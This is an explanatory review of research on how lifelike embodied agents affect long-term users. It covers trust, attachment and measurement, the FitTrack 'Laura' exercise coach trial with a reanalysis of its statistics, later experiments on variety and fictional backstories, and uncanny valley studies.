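# How increasingly human-like virtual agents affect people who use them over time

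## What lifelike agents are and how their effects on users are measured

An embodied agent is a computer-controlled conversational agent with a face or a body. The body may be a robot or appear on a screen or in a headset. Embodied agents are used as health coaches, tutors, shop assistants and companions, and some people talk to one every day for months. Researchers who study this long-term use want to know whether users' trust in the agent grows or fades, whether they form a bond with it, what they come to expect of it, and whether using it leaves them better or worse off.

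A virtual human is an embodied agent with a human appearance that exists only as graphics. A cartoon fox that gives exercise advice on a phone is an embodied agent but not a virtual human. An android, a robot with a human appearance, is also an embodied agent but not a virtual human, because it has a physical body. An avatar is the visible figure of an AI agent, though in older research the word usually means a figure that a person controls, as in a video game. The older meaning can mislead because who controls a figure can affect how people perceive it. According to *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans*, recent meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) found that people report more social presence, the sense of being with another social being, with human-controlled figures than with computer-controlled ones, but behave no differently towards them.

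Researchers use the labels for lifelike agents inconsistently. Gong and Zeng (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *How Users Perceive and Respond to Digital Humans* and found "virtual human", "avatar", "AI companion" and "chatbot" used sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for different things. Of the 51 studies, 28 concerned virtual influencers, which are computer-generated characters with social media followings, and only 3 concerned AI companions or social chatbots. General findings about "digital humans" are therefore often about advertising.

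### Three ways to resemble a person

Human-likeness has three parts that a designer can change separately: appearance, nonverbal behaviour (gaze, gesture, facial expression, the sound of the voice) and conversation. A designer can change only the appearance by replacing a cartoon face with a realistic one and keeping the same script and animation. Gong and Zeng report in their review that more human-looking figures were associated with greater psychological closeness in virtual-reality settings for work and learning. Designers can also keep the same face and change only the nonverbal behaviour. In advertising research from the same review, a smile changed how much empathy people felt for the character, and the effect depended on the kind of advertisement.

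Designers can vary an agent's conversational style without giving it a body. In an experiment from the mid-1990s, participants worked with a desktop computer that gave everyone the same basic information. One version had a dominant style, while the other used questions and suggestions and expressed little confidence. Participants rated the first as dominant and the second as submissive, although every response was prewritten. Conversation also includes most relational behaviour, which is behaviour that designers intend to build a bond, such as small talk, empathy, humour and recalling earlier conversations.

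Many experiments change several parts of an agent at once. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, a recent example, varied appearance, voice and conversational style together. If people trust the more human-like version more, this design cannot show whether the face, the voice or the wording was responsible. *Talking body* is more informative because it treats the human-likeness of the body and that of the voice as separate factors. Greater human-likeness does not always help, either. The uncanny valley is a proposed dip in liking for figures that look almost, but not quite, human.

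### Why people respond socially to machines

The usual explanation is called "computers are social actors". In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning out of habit and without reflection. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it when it was on their team, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment.

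People tend to judge someone more kindly to their face than when a third party asks. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way, and their experiment shows how such effects can be measured. Stanford students worked with a desktop computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test and then displayed praise for its own teaching. The program had no face or voice and never used the word "I". Some students then rated the computer on that same machine, while others rated it on an identical machine in the next room. Those who used the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who moved next door.

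Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves offered an evolutionary reason. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive, so people react to social cues automatically and would have to make an effort not to. They concluded that age, knowledge and experience should make no difference, which is the part of the theory that matters most for understanding months of use.

Anthropomorphism, by contrast, means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to an agent. Someone can thank a navigation system without believing that it has feelings. Reeves and Nass regarded anthropomorphism as a conscious belief that takes effort and lapses when a person is tired. Nicholas Epley and colleagues developed a separate theory, in which a need for social contact is one cause. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) summarises their view that people without human company humanise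 other things to compensate. If they are right, loneliness can cause a bond with an agent as well as result from one. This complicates research on companion apps, whose main purpose is an ongoing social or romantic relationship with an AI character.

Later experiments have not supported the strong form of the "social actors" account. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and the original script. Both groups rated the computer 5.7, so the experiment showed no politeness effect. In 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch tested whether people show robots the kind of politeness that Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) described towards computers in *Are People Polite to Computers*. The data did not support the hypotheses either. In *One size fits all*, a test of social considerateness, participants did not treat robots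 as they treat people.

Heyselaar interprets the result to mean that the effect is limited to technology that is still new to people. Heyselaar also suggests that present-day participants may have been polite on both machines because they assume all computers share data. A desktop computer with every human cue removed is also a poor stand-in for an agent that smiles, speaks and recalls earlier conversations. Still, the failed replication weakens the claim that exposure makes no difference.

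The effect of repeated exposure is less clear. Habituation is the weakening of a reaction as its cause is repeated. A novelty effect is interest or liking that exists because something is new and fades with use. Heyselaar cites the example of robot tutors. Children at first learned more from them than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. Alternatively, the social response may persist but change form. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes the idea that regular users gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with people.

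*The impact of encouraging utterances* (Xiang and Kikuchi, 2026) provides some support for this. Older Japanese adults talked once a week for six weeks with either a human partner or a small robot. Those with the robot confided their worries to it and reported closeness and trust. They also judged its offers of help by whether a robot of that kind could carry them out, while participants with the human partner did not judge offers in the same way. The classic experiments could not have detected this, since they typically consisted of one session with a computer that followed fixed rules and kept no memory of the user.

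### Trust, expectations and wellbeing

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a partner because one expects the partner to be able, well-meaning or honest. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, distinguish subjective trust, which people report, from behavioural trust, which they show through actions such as relying on advice when they are unsure. Marino, Ciliani and colleagues (2025), in *Grasping the Complexity of UX in the Long-Term*, suggest measuring subjective trust with the General Trust Scale, a questionnaire from psychology and sociology. The scale covers trust in people, so researchers have to adapt it for agents. An adapted item might be "I can rely on what this agent tells me", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers can measure behavioural trust by counting how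 often users follow the agent's advice.

Expectations are what people think an agent will be able to do and how they think it will treat them. Marino and colleagues call expectations before use "anticipated experience", which advertising and other people's opinions help to form. No single scale dominates, but researchers can use the Technology Acceptance Model questionnaire, a common measure of how useful and easy to use people think a system is. Before the first session, for example, participants could rate the statement "This agent would help me to exercise more". Rating it again a month later would show whether the expectation was met.

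Wellbeing has an emotional side (how a person feels from day to day) and a cognitive side (how the person judges life as a whole). Xiang and Kikuchi measured the emotional side with the WHO-5 Well-Being Index and the cognitive side with the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Many studies of companions measure loneliness instead, often with a three-item version of the UCLA loneliness scale. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* quotes one of its questions, "how often do you feel you lack companionship?", which people answer with "hardly ever", "sometimes" or "often". A scale with only three answers per question cannot register small changes. Longer scales can miss improvement in people who start near the top, as some of Xiang and Kikuchi's participants did, because their scores have almost no room to rise.

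### Attachment and its neighbours

Attachment is the outcome that writers on AI companions use most loosely. In the tradition that the psychiatrist John Bowlby founded, which *AI in Psychotherapy* summarises, it is a bond with four functions:

- **Proximity seeking:** the person wants to be near the figure or in contact with it.
- **Safe haven:** the person turns to the figure for comfort in distress.
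- **Secure base:** the figure's availability gives the person the confidence to explore and take on difficult things.
- **Separation distress:** the person suffers when the figure is out of reach.

Even in human relationships, one person can serve some of these functions more than others. In *Attachment networks in young adults*, respondents' mothers scored an average of 2.62 for proximity seeking and 9.65 for secure base, while friends scored 11.26 and 6.17. A single score for "attachment to the agent" would hide such a difference. For example, a user might well seek out an agent every evening without drawing any security from it.

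Questionnaires about pets include items on single functions of attachment that can be reworded for agents. A Swiss survey, *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health*, measured separation distress with the statement "I think about this animal when it is not with me", which respondents rated from 0 to 6. Replacing "animal" with "agent" gives a workable item. Scales of attachment anxiety, by contrast, measure how a person relates to people in general, with items such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me", so a high score is not evidence of a bond with a chatbot.

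Liking is a favourable opinion, and a user can like an agent without noticing when it is gone. Companionship is the experience of agreeable company, and it need not involve turning to the companion when distressed. A parasocial tie is a one-sided bond with a media figure, such as a newsreader or a character in a series, who does not know that the viewer exists. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) describes attachment to AI as a special case of the parasocial tie. It is still one-sided, since the user gets support and need not give any, but unlike a media figure, the agent replies to the user.

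Emotional dependence is reliance on an agent for comfort that the user finds hard to reduce or that crowds out other parts of life. Neither attachment nor heavy use is enough to show dependence. People are attached to their partners and parents, and this is not usually considered a problem. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people who spend the same number of hours with an agent may use it for casual enjoyment, for a bit of extra reassurance, or as a central way of managing distress. Researchers cannot distinguish these users with a survey that records only hours.

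Research on coaches and therapists uses the term "working alliance" for the bond between a helper and the person being helped, together with their agreement on tasks and goals. Researchers have used the psychotherapy questionnaire that measures this alliance to study virtual agents, including Laura, an animated exercise coach.

### Study designs

A randomised trial assigns people to agents at random, so the groups should differ only in which agent they use. This is the best design for showing that the agent caused a change, if the groups are large enough for other differences between people to even out. Xiang and Kikuchi randomised 18 people into four groups of four or five. In groups this small, one cheerful participant can move the average, so Xiang and Kikuchi are right to call their results preliminary.

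In a repeated-measures experiment, the same people give ratings several times, or each person tries every version of the agent. Each participant serves as their own comparison, which removes much of the noise. Xiang and Kikuchi cite a five-week study in which adults had ten sessions with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and over that time disclosed more about themselves, felt less lonely and perceived more social presence. By contrast, Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people rated a "friend" chatbot lower for intimacy and likability with each conversation. If everyone in such a study gets the same agent, the researcher cannot rule out that the change came from the passage of time or the research team's attention.

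In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions in several waves, without intervening in their lives. *Robots as social companions* (2025) followed 400 children over five waves to see how perceived companionship and social presence with a robot affect each other. Panels can include many people and run for a long time, and they show which change came first, but they provide weaker evidence about causes. For example, someone going through a divorce may start using a companion app and grow lonelier in the same month without either causing the other.

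In interview studies, people describe in their own words what an agent means to them, and they often raise things that no questionnaire covered. These studies cannot show how common those things are. Xiang and Kikuchi describe two studies of Hyodol, a companion robot for older people in South Korea, with different results. In a six-month intervention, effects appeared at three months and had gone by six. In a qualitative study, people who had kept the robot for 18 months on average described it as a health coach, a pleasure and sometimes a substitute for family. Both findings can be true, because anyone who had lost interest and given the robot back would not have been in the second study.

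### Reading a standardised difference

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into a standardised difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Suppose 50 people use a coach with a face, 50 use the same coach without one, and all rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. The average is 5.0 with the face and 4.6 without, and the standard deviation is 0.8 in both groups. The standardised difference is (5.0 − 4.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

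Zhou and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means that the average user of the coach with a face trusts it more than about 69% of the other group trust theirs. The groups still overlap heavily, and a random user of the coach with a face will report more trust than a random user from the other group about 64% of the time. If the scores had been twice as spread out, the same gap of 0.4 points would have counted as only 0.25.

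Zhou and colleagues compared people's responses to agents and to humans who did the same job equally well. A negative difference means the agents scored lower. The average difference was −0.65 for helpful behaviour towards the partner, −0.28 for social presence and −0.11 for subjective trust. The 95% confidence interval for trust (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −0.23 to 0.01. It includes zero, so the data do not establish a difference in trust. Results also varied a lot between studies.

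A large effect from a small study deserves suspicion. The 1994 politeness result, from about 20 people, works out to an effect size of roughly 1.6, twice the threshold for "large". Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an effect size of −0.03.

### What counts as long-term

Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as long-term interaction. Xiang and Kikuchi mention two criteria in use: at least five sessions, or at least three sessions over three consecutive days. The three-day criterion comes from *Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025), where the wording is slightly stricter, "more than three sessions across 3 consecutive days". A study can meet any of these criteria within a week. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) proposes a more demanding test, that the interaction must last until after the novelty effect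 fades. This test is closer to what matters, but nobody can say in advance when the novelty will fade, and the time presumably differs between a museum guide and a companion.

Even by their lenient criterion, Matheus and colleagues found only 120 long-term studies of social robots from 2003 to 2023. The count is far lower for agents on a screen. Marino and colleagues report that of 147 publications on embodied agents, 13 evaluated the user's experience and 3 did so over time. (Their abstract gives 147 but the results section gives 471, so one is probably a typo.) The three may cover only two projects, because one is the protocol for an observational study of a virtual coach and another appears to report the same study.

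The count of 13 understates the size of the field, though, because Marino and colleagues left out robots, virtual reality and conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work. It also doesn't include the 2005 trial of Laura. Gong and Zeng, who used different search terms and excluded robots and health care, also found mostly short-term or one-off measurements. Much of the longest evidence on repeated use comes from robots and from text and voice systems. Robots are physically present with the user, and text systems have no face for the user to get used to, so studies of them don't directly test how a virtual human affects someone over a year.

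## Laura, an animated exercise coach used daily for a month

In autumn 2002, 101 people, mostly students recruited around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started a month-long exercise programme called FitTrack on their home computers. About two-thirds of them talked to Laura, an animated woman who played an exercise adviser. Bickmore and Picard published the trial in 2005 in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*. They wrote that earlier researchers had tested conversational agents only in single sessions. They thought this was risky and gave the example of the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, which presumably did well in short tests before its release but infuriated many people who had to deal with it repeatedly.

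The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Everyone wore a pedometer, recorded their activity, saw charts of their progress and could read pages about walking. One group got only these tools. Another also talked to a version of Laura with relational behaviour, and the third to a version without it. All three groups had targets of 30 minutes of moderate activity on most days and 10,000 steps a day. The programme stopped after 30 days, and two weeks later the researchers asked participants to log in one last time.

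The analysis covers the 91 people who completed the first week: 33 with the relational Laura, 27 with the comparison Laura and 31 with no agent. Laura had scripts for 30 daily conversations, but few people had that many. The average participant logged in on 18 or 19 of the 30 days, according to Bickmore's *Relational Agents* (2003), the doctoral thesis behind the trial.

### How Laura worked

Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and users answered by picking a phrase from a menu. Bickmore and Picard chose menus because speech recognition could not yet handle small talk. Menus also let the writers prepare a fitting reply to each choice. Laura sometimes asked for a typed answer, but the program ignored most of what people typed.

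Laura's dialogue was a network of almost 1,000 states. Each state held something for Laura to say, usually in two or more wordings that the program chose between at random, and the user's menu choice determined the next state. The program also saved facts about the user for later conversations. If a user said they liked exercising with a friend, Laura could bring that up on another day. After a good week, Laura might suggest a film or a Chinese meal as a reward, depending on the user's tastes.

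Each conversation with Laura lasted a few minutes. She walked onto the screen, greeted the user, went over the previous day's exercise, talked through any obstacles and agreed a goal for the next day. Separate software chose the body language for each line, including hand gestures, nods, raised eyebrows, shifts of posture and glances towards and away from the user. The dialogue writers had labelled each passage as task talk, social talk, empathy or encouragement, and the label changed Laura's facial expression, intonation and apparent distance from the user. When someone reported feeling ill, for example, Laura moved closer and looked concerned.

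Laura did not pretend to be a person. The agent expressed sympathy for the user but claimed no other emotions and no personal history (Bickmore, Gruber and Picard, 2005, *Establishing the computer–patient working alliance in automated health behavior change interventions*). Its jokes also acknowledged that it was not human, as in "If I actually had a mouth I think I'd like Japanese food."

### What the comparison version left out

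The two versions of Laura gave the same exercise advice but differed in eight ways.

| Behaviour | Relational Laura | Comparison Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Every day | None |
| Sympathy when the user felt bad | Every day | None |
| Talk about the time since the last meeting | Every day | None |
| Humour | Frequent | None |
| Talk about how the two were getting on | Frequent | Minimal |
| Form of address | As to a friend | As to a stranger |
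| Politeness | Suited to someone close | Suited to someone distant |
| Gestures, nods, gaze and closeness on screen | High | Low |

Both versions of Laura had the same body, so FitTrack tested the effects of her behaviour, not her appearance. The versions differed mostly in conversation and partly in nonverbal behaviour. Because the researchers removed all of these behaviours from one version at once, the trial cannot show whether the small talk, the sympathy or the nodding mattered most.

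The relational Laura also had more to talk about, so its conversations varied more from day to day. Some of its advantage may have come from this variety rather than from a feeling of friendship. The study also had no group that received the same dialogue without an animated figure, so it couldn't show whether Laura needed a body. Bickmore lists this comparison as future work.

Even so, the study's design is better than most. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of relationship-building in health apps, found few studies that randomly assigned people to versions with and without it.

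### A closer bond but no extra exercise

The main measure was the 36-item Working Alliance Inventory, which gives separate scores for bond, tasks and goals. The researchers reworded some items so that people who knew Laura was a program could answer honestly. For one item, users judged whether Laura understood them, "at least in the best way she can".

The researchers also recorded how people said goodbye. At the end of the last conversation, the menu let users choose between a plain "Bye" and a sentimental farewell telling Laura they would miss her.

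| Measure | Relational Laura | Comparison Laura | Reported p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond, day 7 (out of 7) | 4.51 | 4.30 | 0.043 |
| Bond, day 27 (out of 7) | 4.64 | 4.33 | 0.014 |
| Liking, day 30 (out of 7) | 5.21 | 4.61 | 0.023 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 30 (out of 4) | 2.52 | 2.04 | 0.009 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, day 44 (out of 4) | 2.62 | 2.04 | 0.037 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | 69% | 35% | 0.004 |

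The groups did not differ in how much they agreed with Laura on tasks and goals, unsurprisingly, since Bickmore had written very little dialogue for negotiating either. In both groups the bond score stayed about the same from day 7 to day 27. The gap between the groups did not shrink, though it should have if small talk and sympathy had worked only through novelty. But this evidence covers just under three weeks and starts after the first week, by which time much of the novelty may already have worn off.

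The group with the relational Laura expressed a stronger wish to continue than the comparison group but logged in no more often (17.6 days against 19.2). Three people, all from the relational group, begged the researchers to keep the system running. The one Bickmore quotes at length mainly wanted to continue recording steps. When participants rated FitTrack's features, 57% called the progress charts very or extremely useful, and 15% said the same of Laura.

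The closer bond did not lead to more exercise. In the last week of the programme, people with the relational Laura averaged 6.22 days with at least 30 minutes of activity, and people with the comparison Laura averaged 6.25. The two groups' pedometers showed 9,523 and 10,435 steps a day respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a bond may not be enough without agreement on tasks and goals, and that they had too few participants to detect an effect.

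Before the programme began, 54 of the 91 participants already reported more than 30 minutes of activity a day, so the researchers ran a second analysis on the 46 least active. Among them, people with either version of Laura reached the 30-minute target on 5.7 days in the final week, against 3.4 days for people with no agent. The two versions again did about equally well. This is the trial's best evidence that an agent helped anyone to exercise, but it's weak. The researchers defined the subgroup after the trial had begun, and included people whose activity was low either before the programme or in its first week. Membership could therefore depend on how someone had responded to Laura, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

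Two weeks after the programme ended, 63% of those who completed the study were back at or below their original level of activity. Bickmore and Picard cite an expert on behaviour change who considered a quick rise and fall typical of face-to-face counselling, and they infer that the relational Laura had reproduced some of its effects. This reading is generous, since people who had never seen Laura relapsed almost as much. The average fall was between 2.2 and 2.6 active days a week in all three groups. The follow-up also coincided with the start of the Boston winter and, for many participants, with Thanksgiving.

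### Checking the numbers

Bickmore and Picard used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted and halve the p-value when the result goes that way. With the more usual two-tailed test, the bond on day 7 (p = 0.086) and the wish to continue on day 44 (p = 0.074) would not be significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The bond on day 27, the farewells and the wish to continue on day 30 would still be significant, as would liking, though narrowly. The researchers also ran dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance.

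On day 27, the average bond scores were 4.64 and 4.33, with standard deviations of 1.00 and 0.95, or about 0.98 when pooled. The standardised difference calculated from these published figures is (4.64 − 4.33) / 0.98 = 0.32, which is small by the usual convention.

These figures don't match the reported test. An ordinary two-group test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

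t = (difference between averages) / (standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The article reports 57 degrees of freedom, which means 59 people, and the drop-out figures suggest that 27 used the comparison Laura and 32 used the relational one. The square root is then 0.26, and t is 0.31 / (0.98 × 0.26), or about 1.2, whereas the article reports 2.26. A t of 1.2 would not be significant even in a one-tailed test, which needs about 1.67.

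The most likely explanation is that the averages and the test come from different sets of people. The thesis gives the farewell rates as 0.348 and 0.690, which match 8 out of 23 and 20 out of 29. The liking scores also fit groups of 23 and 29. So the printed averages seem to describe 52 people with complete answers, while the test used all 59 who filled in the questionnaire on day 27. One-tailed testing cannot explain the discrepancy, because it changes the p-value but not t.

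If that is right, the seven missing people made the gap wider, perhaps because a few who disliked the comparison version of Laura skipped the final questions. A t of 2.26 with 27 and 32 people corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.6. This is a reconstruction, and a misprint is also possible, so Laura's effect on the bond is better treated as a range from 0.3 to 0.6 than as a single number.

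A later text-based agent did not produce this effect. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* reports an experiment in which 121 people followed a physical activity programme in an app, with or without relational content and human visual cues in its messages. Neither made any difference to the working alliance. People who felt a stronger alliance answered the agent on more days, but this correlation may arise because keen exercisers like their coach more. Laura had a face, a voice and body language, which may be necessary for the effect, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

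### Why users tired of Laura

Repetition was the most common complaint about Laura. Most of the people Bickmore interviewed found the conversations predictable at some point in the month, despite the thousand states and the random wordings. One person could almost guess Laura's lines after six or seven days, another had started to check email between them, and a third clicked on random replies to see what would happen. Laura had only one gesture for each purpose, and the questions often came in the same order.

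Several people said that the repetition made them less keen to exercise, and it also damaged their bond with Laura. One did whatever Laura asked while every response seemed new, but lost that motivation after recognising the lines. Another compared Laura to a person who offers encouragement in exactly the same words every day and, after a while, no longer seems to care.

It is odd, then, that the average bond score held steady. Perhaps too few people minded the repetition to change the average, or perhaps users can find an agent boring and still say they trust it. The trial measured the bond only twice, so it can't show which explanation is right. *Issues in Designing Agents for Long Term Behavior Change* (Bickmore, Schulman and Sidner, 2009) still described how much variety an agent needs as an open question.

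### More variety and an invented life

Bickmore's group then tested two remedies in randomised experiments with people in their mid-fifties or older. Participants talked to an animated exercise counsellor at home, up to once a day, and received a dollar for each day they completed a conversation. Their pedometers sent step counts straight to the computer.

The first experiment tested the effect of variety on 24 people. One version of the counsellor always used the same words in the same order in front of the same background. The other picked at random from five conversation structures, several wordings for every line and five backgrounds. Participants used their first version for about 100 days on average, and the 18 who remained then switched to the other for another 126 days.

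People found the varied counsellor less repetitive than the unvarying one, talked to it on more days and more often gave the highest rating for wanting to continue. They also walked less with it, by an estimated 848 steps a day, although this gap shrank over time. The researchers suggest that hearing identical feedback every day may help to form a habit, that talking to the counsellor more often may make each talk less effective, or that people may take an entertaining counsellor less seriously.

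The second experiment gave the counsellor a life story, which some FitTrack users had wanted. One had wished that Laura could imitate a real person's life instead of mentioning that she was limited to a box on the screen. Many researchers thought that giving a computer childhood memories would be unethical. The group therefore randomised 26 people to hear the same stories told either as the counsellor's own or as a human friend's. The wording was otherwise almost identical, and people heard the stories for about four weeks on average.

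Participants who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor on any given day. Enjoyment fell in both groups by about 0.035 points a day on a five-point scale, or roughly one point in a month, probably because the counsellor had few story fragments. Once again, the group that used the counsellor more walked less.

Hardly any participants felt deceived by the counsellor. After the first conversation, their average rating of its dishonesty was 1.69 out of 5. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups and did not change over time. The researchers concluded that users will accept an agent's fictional life if it would be plausible for a human character.

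This result shows less than it seems to. A program has no human friends either, so both groups heard fiction, and no group had a counsellor that told no stories. With 13 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. Feeling deceived is also different from being deceived. Everyone in this study knew they were talking to a computer character in a research project. Someone who meets a more convincing virtual human outside a laboratory may not have that protection.

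*Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review by other researchers, summarizes the two experiments as showing better engagement but worse behaviour. The samples were tiny, so a larger trial may not find the same loss of steps. Still, developers of health agents often treat frequent use as a sign of success, and in these experiments greater use came with fewer steps.

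### The worry about replacing people

Bickmore and Picard's main concern was that, if agents like Laura succeeded, they could replace relationships that people already have or would otherwise have formed, and so divide society further. But they thought agents could also bring people together, for example by helping people practise conversation if they find it difficult, or by contacting a user's best friend after a run of bad days at work to arrange an outing. They also warned that an agent that has earned someone's trust over months would be a more powerful tool for advertisers than any ordinary advertisement.

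The FitTrack study didn't measure loneliness or time spent with other people, so it didn't test any of this. A later two-month trial of a similar coach with 21 older adults did measure loneliness and found no significant effect. A few minutes a day with an exercise coach is also a weak test of this worry, which is more pressing for agents that offer friendship or romance.

### What changes when a language model writes the dialogue

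A language model can remove the most obvious repetition by varying how an agent words its encouragement and questions. But some FitTrack users were tired of going through the same routine every day, and an agent that varies its wording can still ask its questions in the same order.

Language models also let users answer in their own words. One FitTrack participant, who worked from home with two small children, couldn't find a menu option to explain why exercise was difficult. A language model can respond to such an explanation. But Bickmore had defended menus partly because they showed users exactly what Laura could handle. Free conversation doesn't show them this, so users have to discover the agent's limits for themselves, and fluent replies may lead them to expect more than it can do.

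Developers still have to build memory into an agent, which can recall last week's conversation only if they store it and supply it to the model. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, researchers describe using a stress-management chatbot themselves for four weeks. They rarely questioned the quality of its exercises, but they became frustrated because the moods and reflections they logged seemed to vanish. They wanted evidence that the chatbot was using what they had told it, such as a reference to an earlier conversation, rather than more warmth. *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, a review of health agents, likewise lists recall of past conversations and some variety in behaviour as critical to building a relationship.

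A scripted agent's writers decide what it will claim about itself. Laura never claimed to have had a childhood because her script didn't include one. A model that generates its own lines can make up a past when asked a casual question, so developers who want their agent to be truthful about what it is have to instruct it to be, and then check that it follows the instruction over months of use.

Experiments are also harder to control with language models. Bickmore could delete the small talk from Laura's script and know exactly what each group might hear. Researchers can prompt a model to be warm with one group and businesslike with another, but every participant will have a different conversation, and a user who confides in the businesslike version may well get a sympathetic reply.

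## An android and a mechanical robot met three times: does the uncanny valley fade?

The FitTrack trial left open how users react over time to a more lifelike body. The best-known prediction comes from the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed in 1970 that people warm to a machine as it looks more human, but only up to a point. When the resemblance is close but still imperfect, their affinity for it drops sharply and they find it cold and eerie. Affinity recovers as the figure approaches a healthy human. On a graph with human-likeness along the bottom and affinity up the side, the drop and recovery form a valley.

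According to *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024), Mori put industrial robots at the low end of the curve, zombies and motorised artificial hands at the bottom of the valley, and traditional Japanese theatre puppets on the slope up the far side. He also expected movement to strengthen the reaction, so a moving android would disturb people more than a still one.

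Mori's word for the vertical axis, *shinwakan*, has no exact English equivalent, and researchers have measured it as familiarity, liking, warmth or (in reverse) eeriness. These measures don't always match. In *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) give the example of the conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*. Viewers may feel warmly toward him but find the animation uncanny.

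Most tests of the uncanny valley use pictures or clips of figures that people have never seen before, but the face of an agent someone talks to every day soon becomes familiar. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) was the first study of the effect in repeated live meetings with robots.

### Why a near-human figure might disturb people

Mismatched cues are one possible cause of the uncanny valley. People may be disturbed by a human face with a synthetic voice, or by realistic skin with eyes that don't move properly. Złotowski and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which a face and voice that differed in realism were enough to produce the effect.

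Another explanation is category confusion, in which people feel uneasy because they can't tell whether they are looking at a person or a thing. The evidence is mixed. Some researchers who blended human faces with artificial ones found that people reacted positively to ambiguous blends near the human end, where the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts unease.

Threat-avoidance theories explain the uncanny valley through evolution. Pale skin or an odd gait can be a sign of disease, so our ancestors would have benefited from avoiding people who looked slightly wrong. An almost human figure may set off the same reaction by accident.

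Unease may also depend on whether people think the figure can feel. Gray and Wegner argued in 2012 that machines are uncanny when they seem to have experiences, and people when they seem to lack them. An experiment with virtual characters fits this idea, since the characters viewers found most uncanny were those that did not look startled by a scream.

These accounts imply different effects of long-term use. Category confusion should clear up once a user knows what the agent is, and wariness of disease might fade as meetings pass without harm. But mismatched cues remain at every meeting, and an agent that talks fluently for months may come to seem more capable of feeling.

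The uncanny valley reaction is very fast, so knowing that a figure is harmless may not be enough to stop it. In *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, Yam, Gong and Xu (2024) showed 41 people human and robot faces for either 50 milliseconds or three seconds. The effect was similar at both durations, so it does not require reflection.

### How strong the effect is

Researchers disagree about how affinity changes with human-likeness. Kätsyri and colleagues found in 2019 that it rose without a dip, a pattern known as the "uncanny slope". Bartneck and colleagues found in one study that people preferred toy robots even to humans, which would make the valley a cliff. In another study, they found that people liked an android as much as a human.

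Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effects from 72 studies. The average Hedges' g, a standardised difference corrected for small samples, was 1.01, which is large by the usual convention. The effect size varied with how researchers had made the figures differ.

| How researchers varied the figures | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting the features of a face | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
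| Comparing existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| Rendering figures more or less realistically | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
| Blending one image into another | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |

Several techniques produced no significant effect, including swapping features between faces, pairing a face with the wrong kind of voice, and altering emotional expressions. This is some evidence against the mismatched-cues account, though few studies used these techniques. Real-life encounters had no significant effect either, but that category included only one paper, apparently the Złotowski experiment.

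The average of 1.01 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and when Diel and colleagues removed the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 otherwise eligible studies that reported too few numbers, mainly for non-significant results. Many studies compared pictures that differed in lighting, expression and pose as well as in human-likeness. Only three studies that compared existing figures standardised these, and their average was 0.82, with an interval that included zero.

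The average also combines two different comparisons. The difference between near-human figures and real humans was 1.34, but between near-human and clearly artificial figures it was only 0.64. The smaller number is the relevant one for a designer deciding between a cartoon and a realistic face, since a real human isn't an option. Diel and colleagues suspect that part of the gap between the two numbers comes from questions about warmth and likability, on which humans score higher than almost anything else.

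Overall, the evidence that people find some near-human figures eerie is good, and the evidence for the exact curve that Mori drew is weaker.

### Two predictions about repeated contact

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Robert Zajonc demonstrated this "mere exposure" effect in 1968 with foreign words and photographs of faces. The effect is strongest for things people feel neutral about at first, while habituation weakens strong initial reactions. Both should make an eerie agent less eerie.

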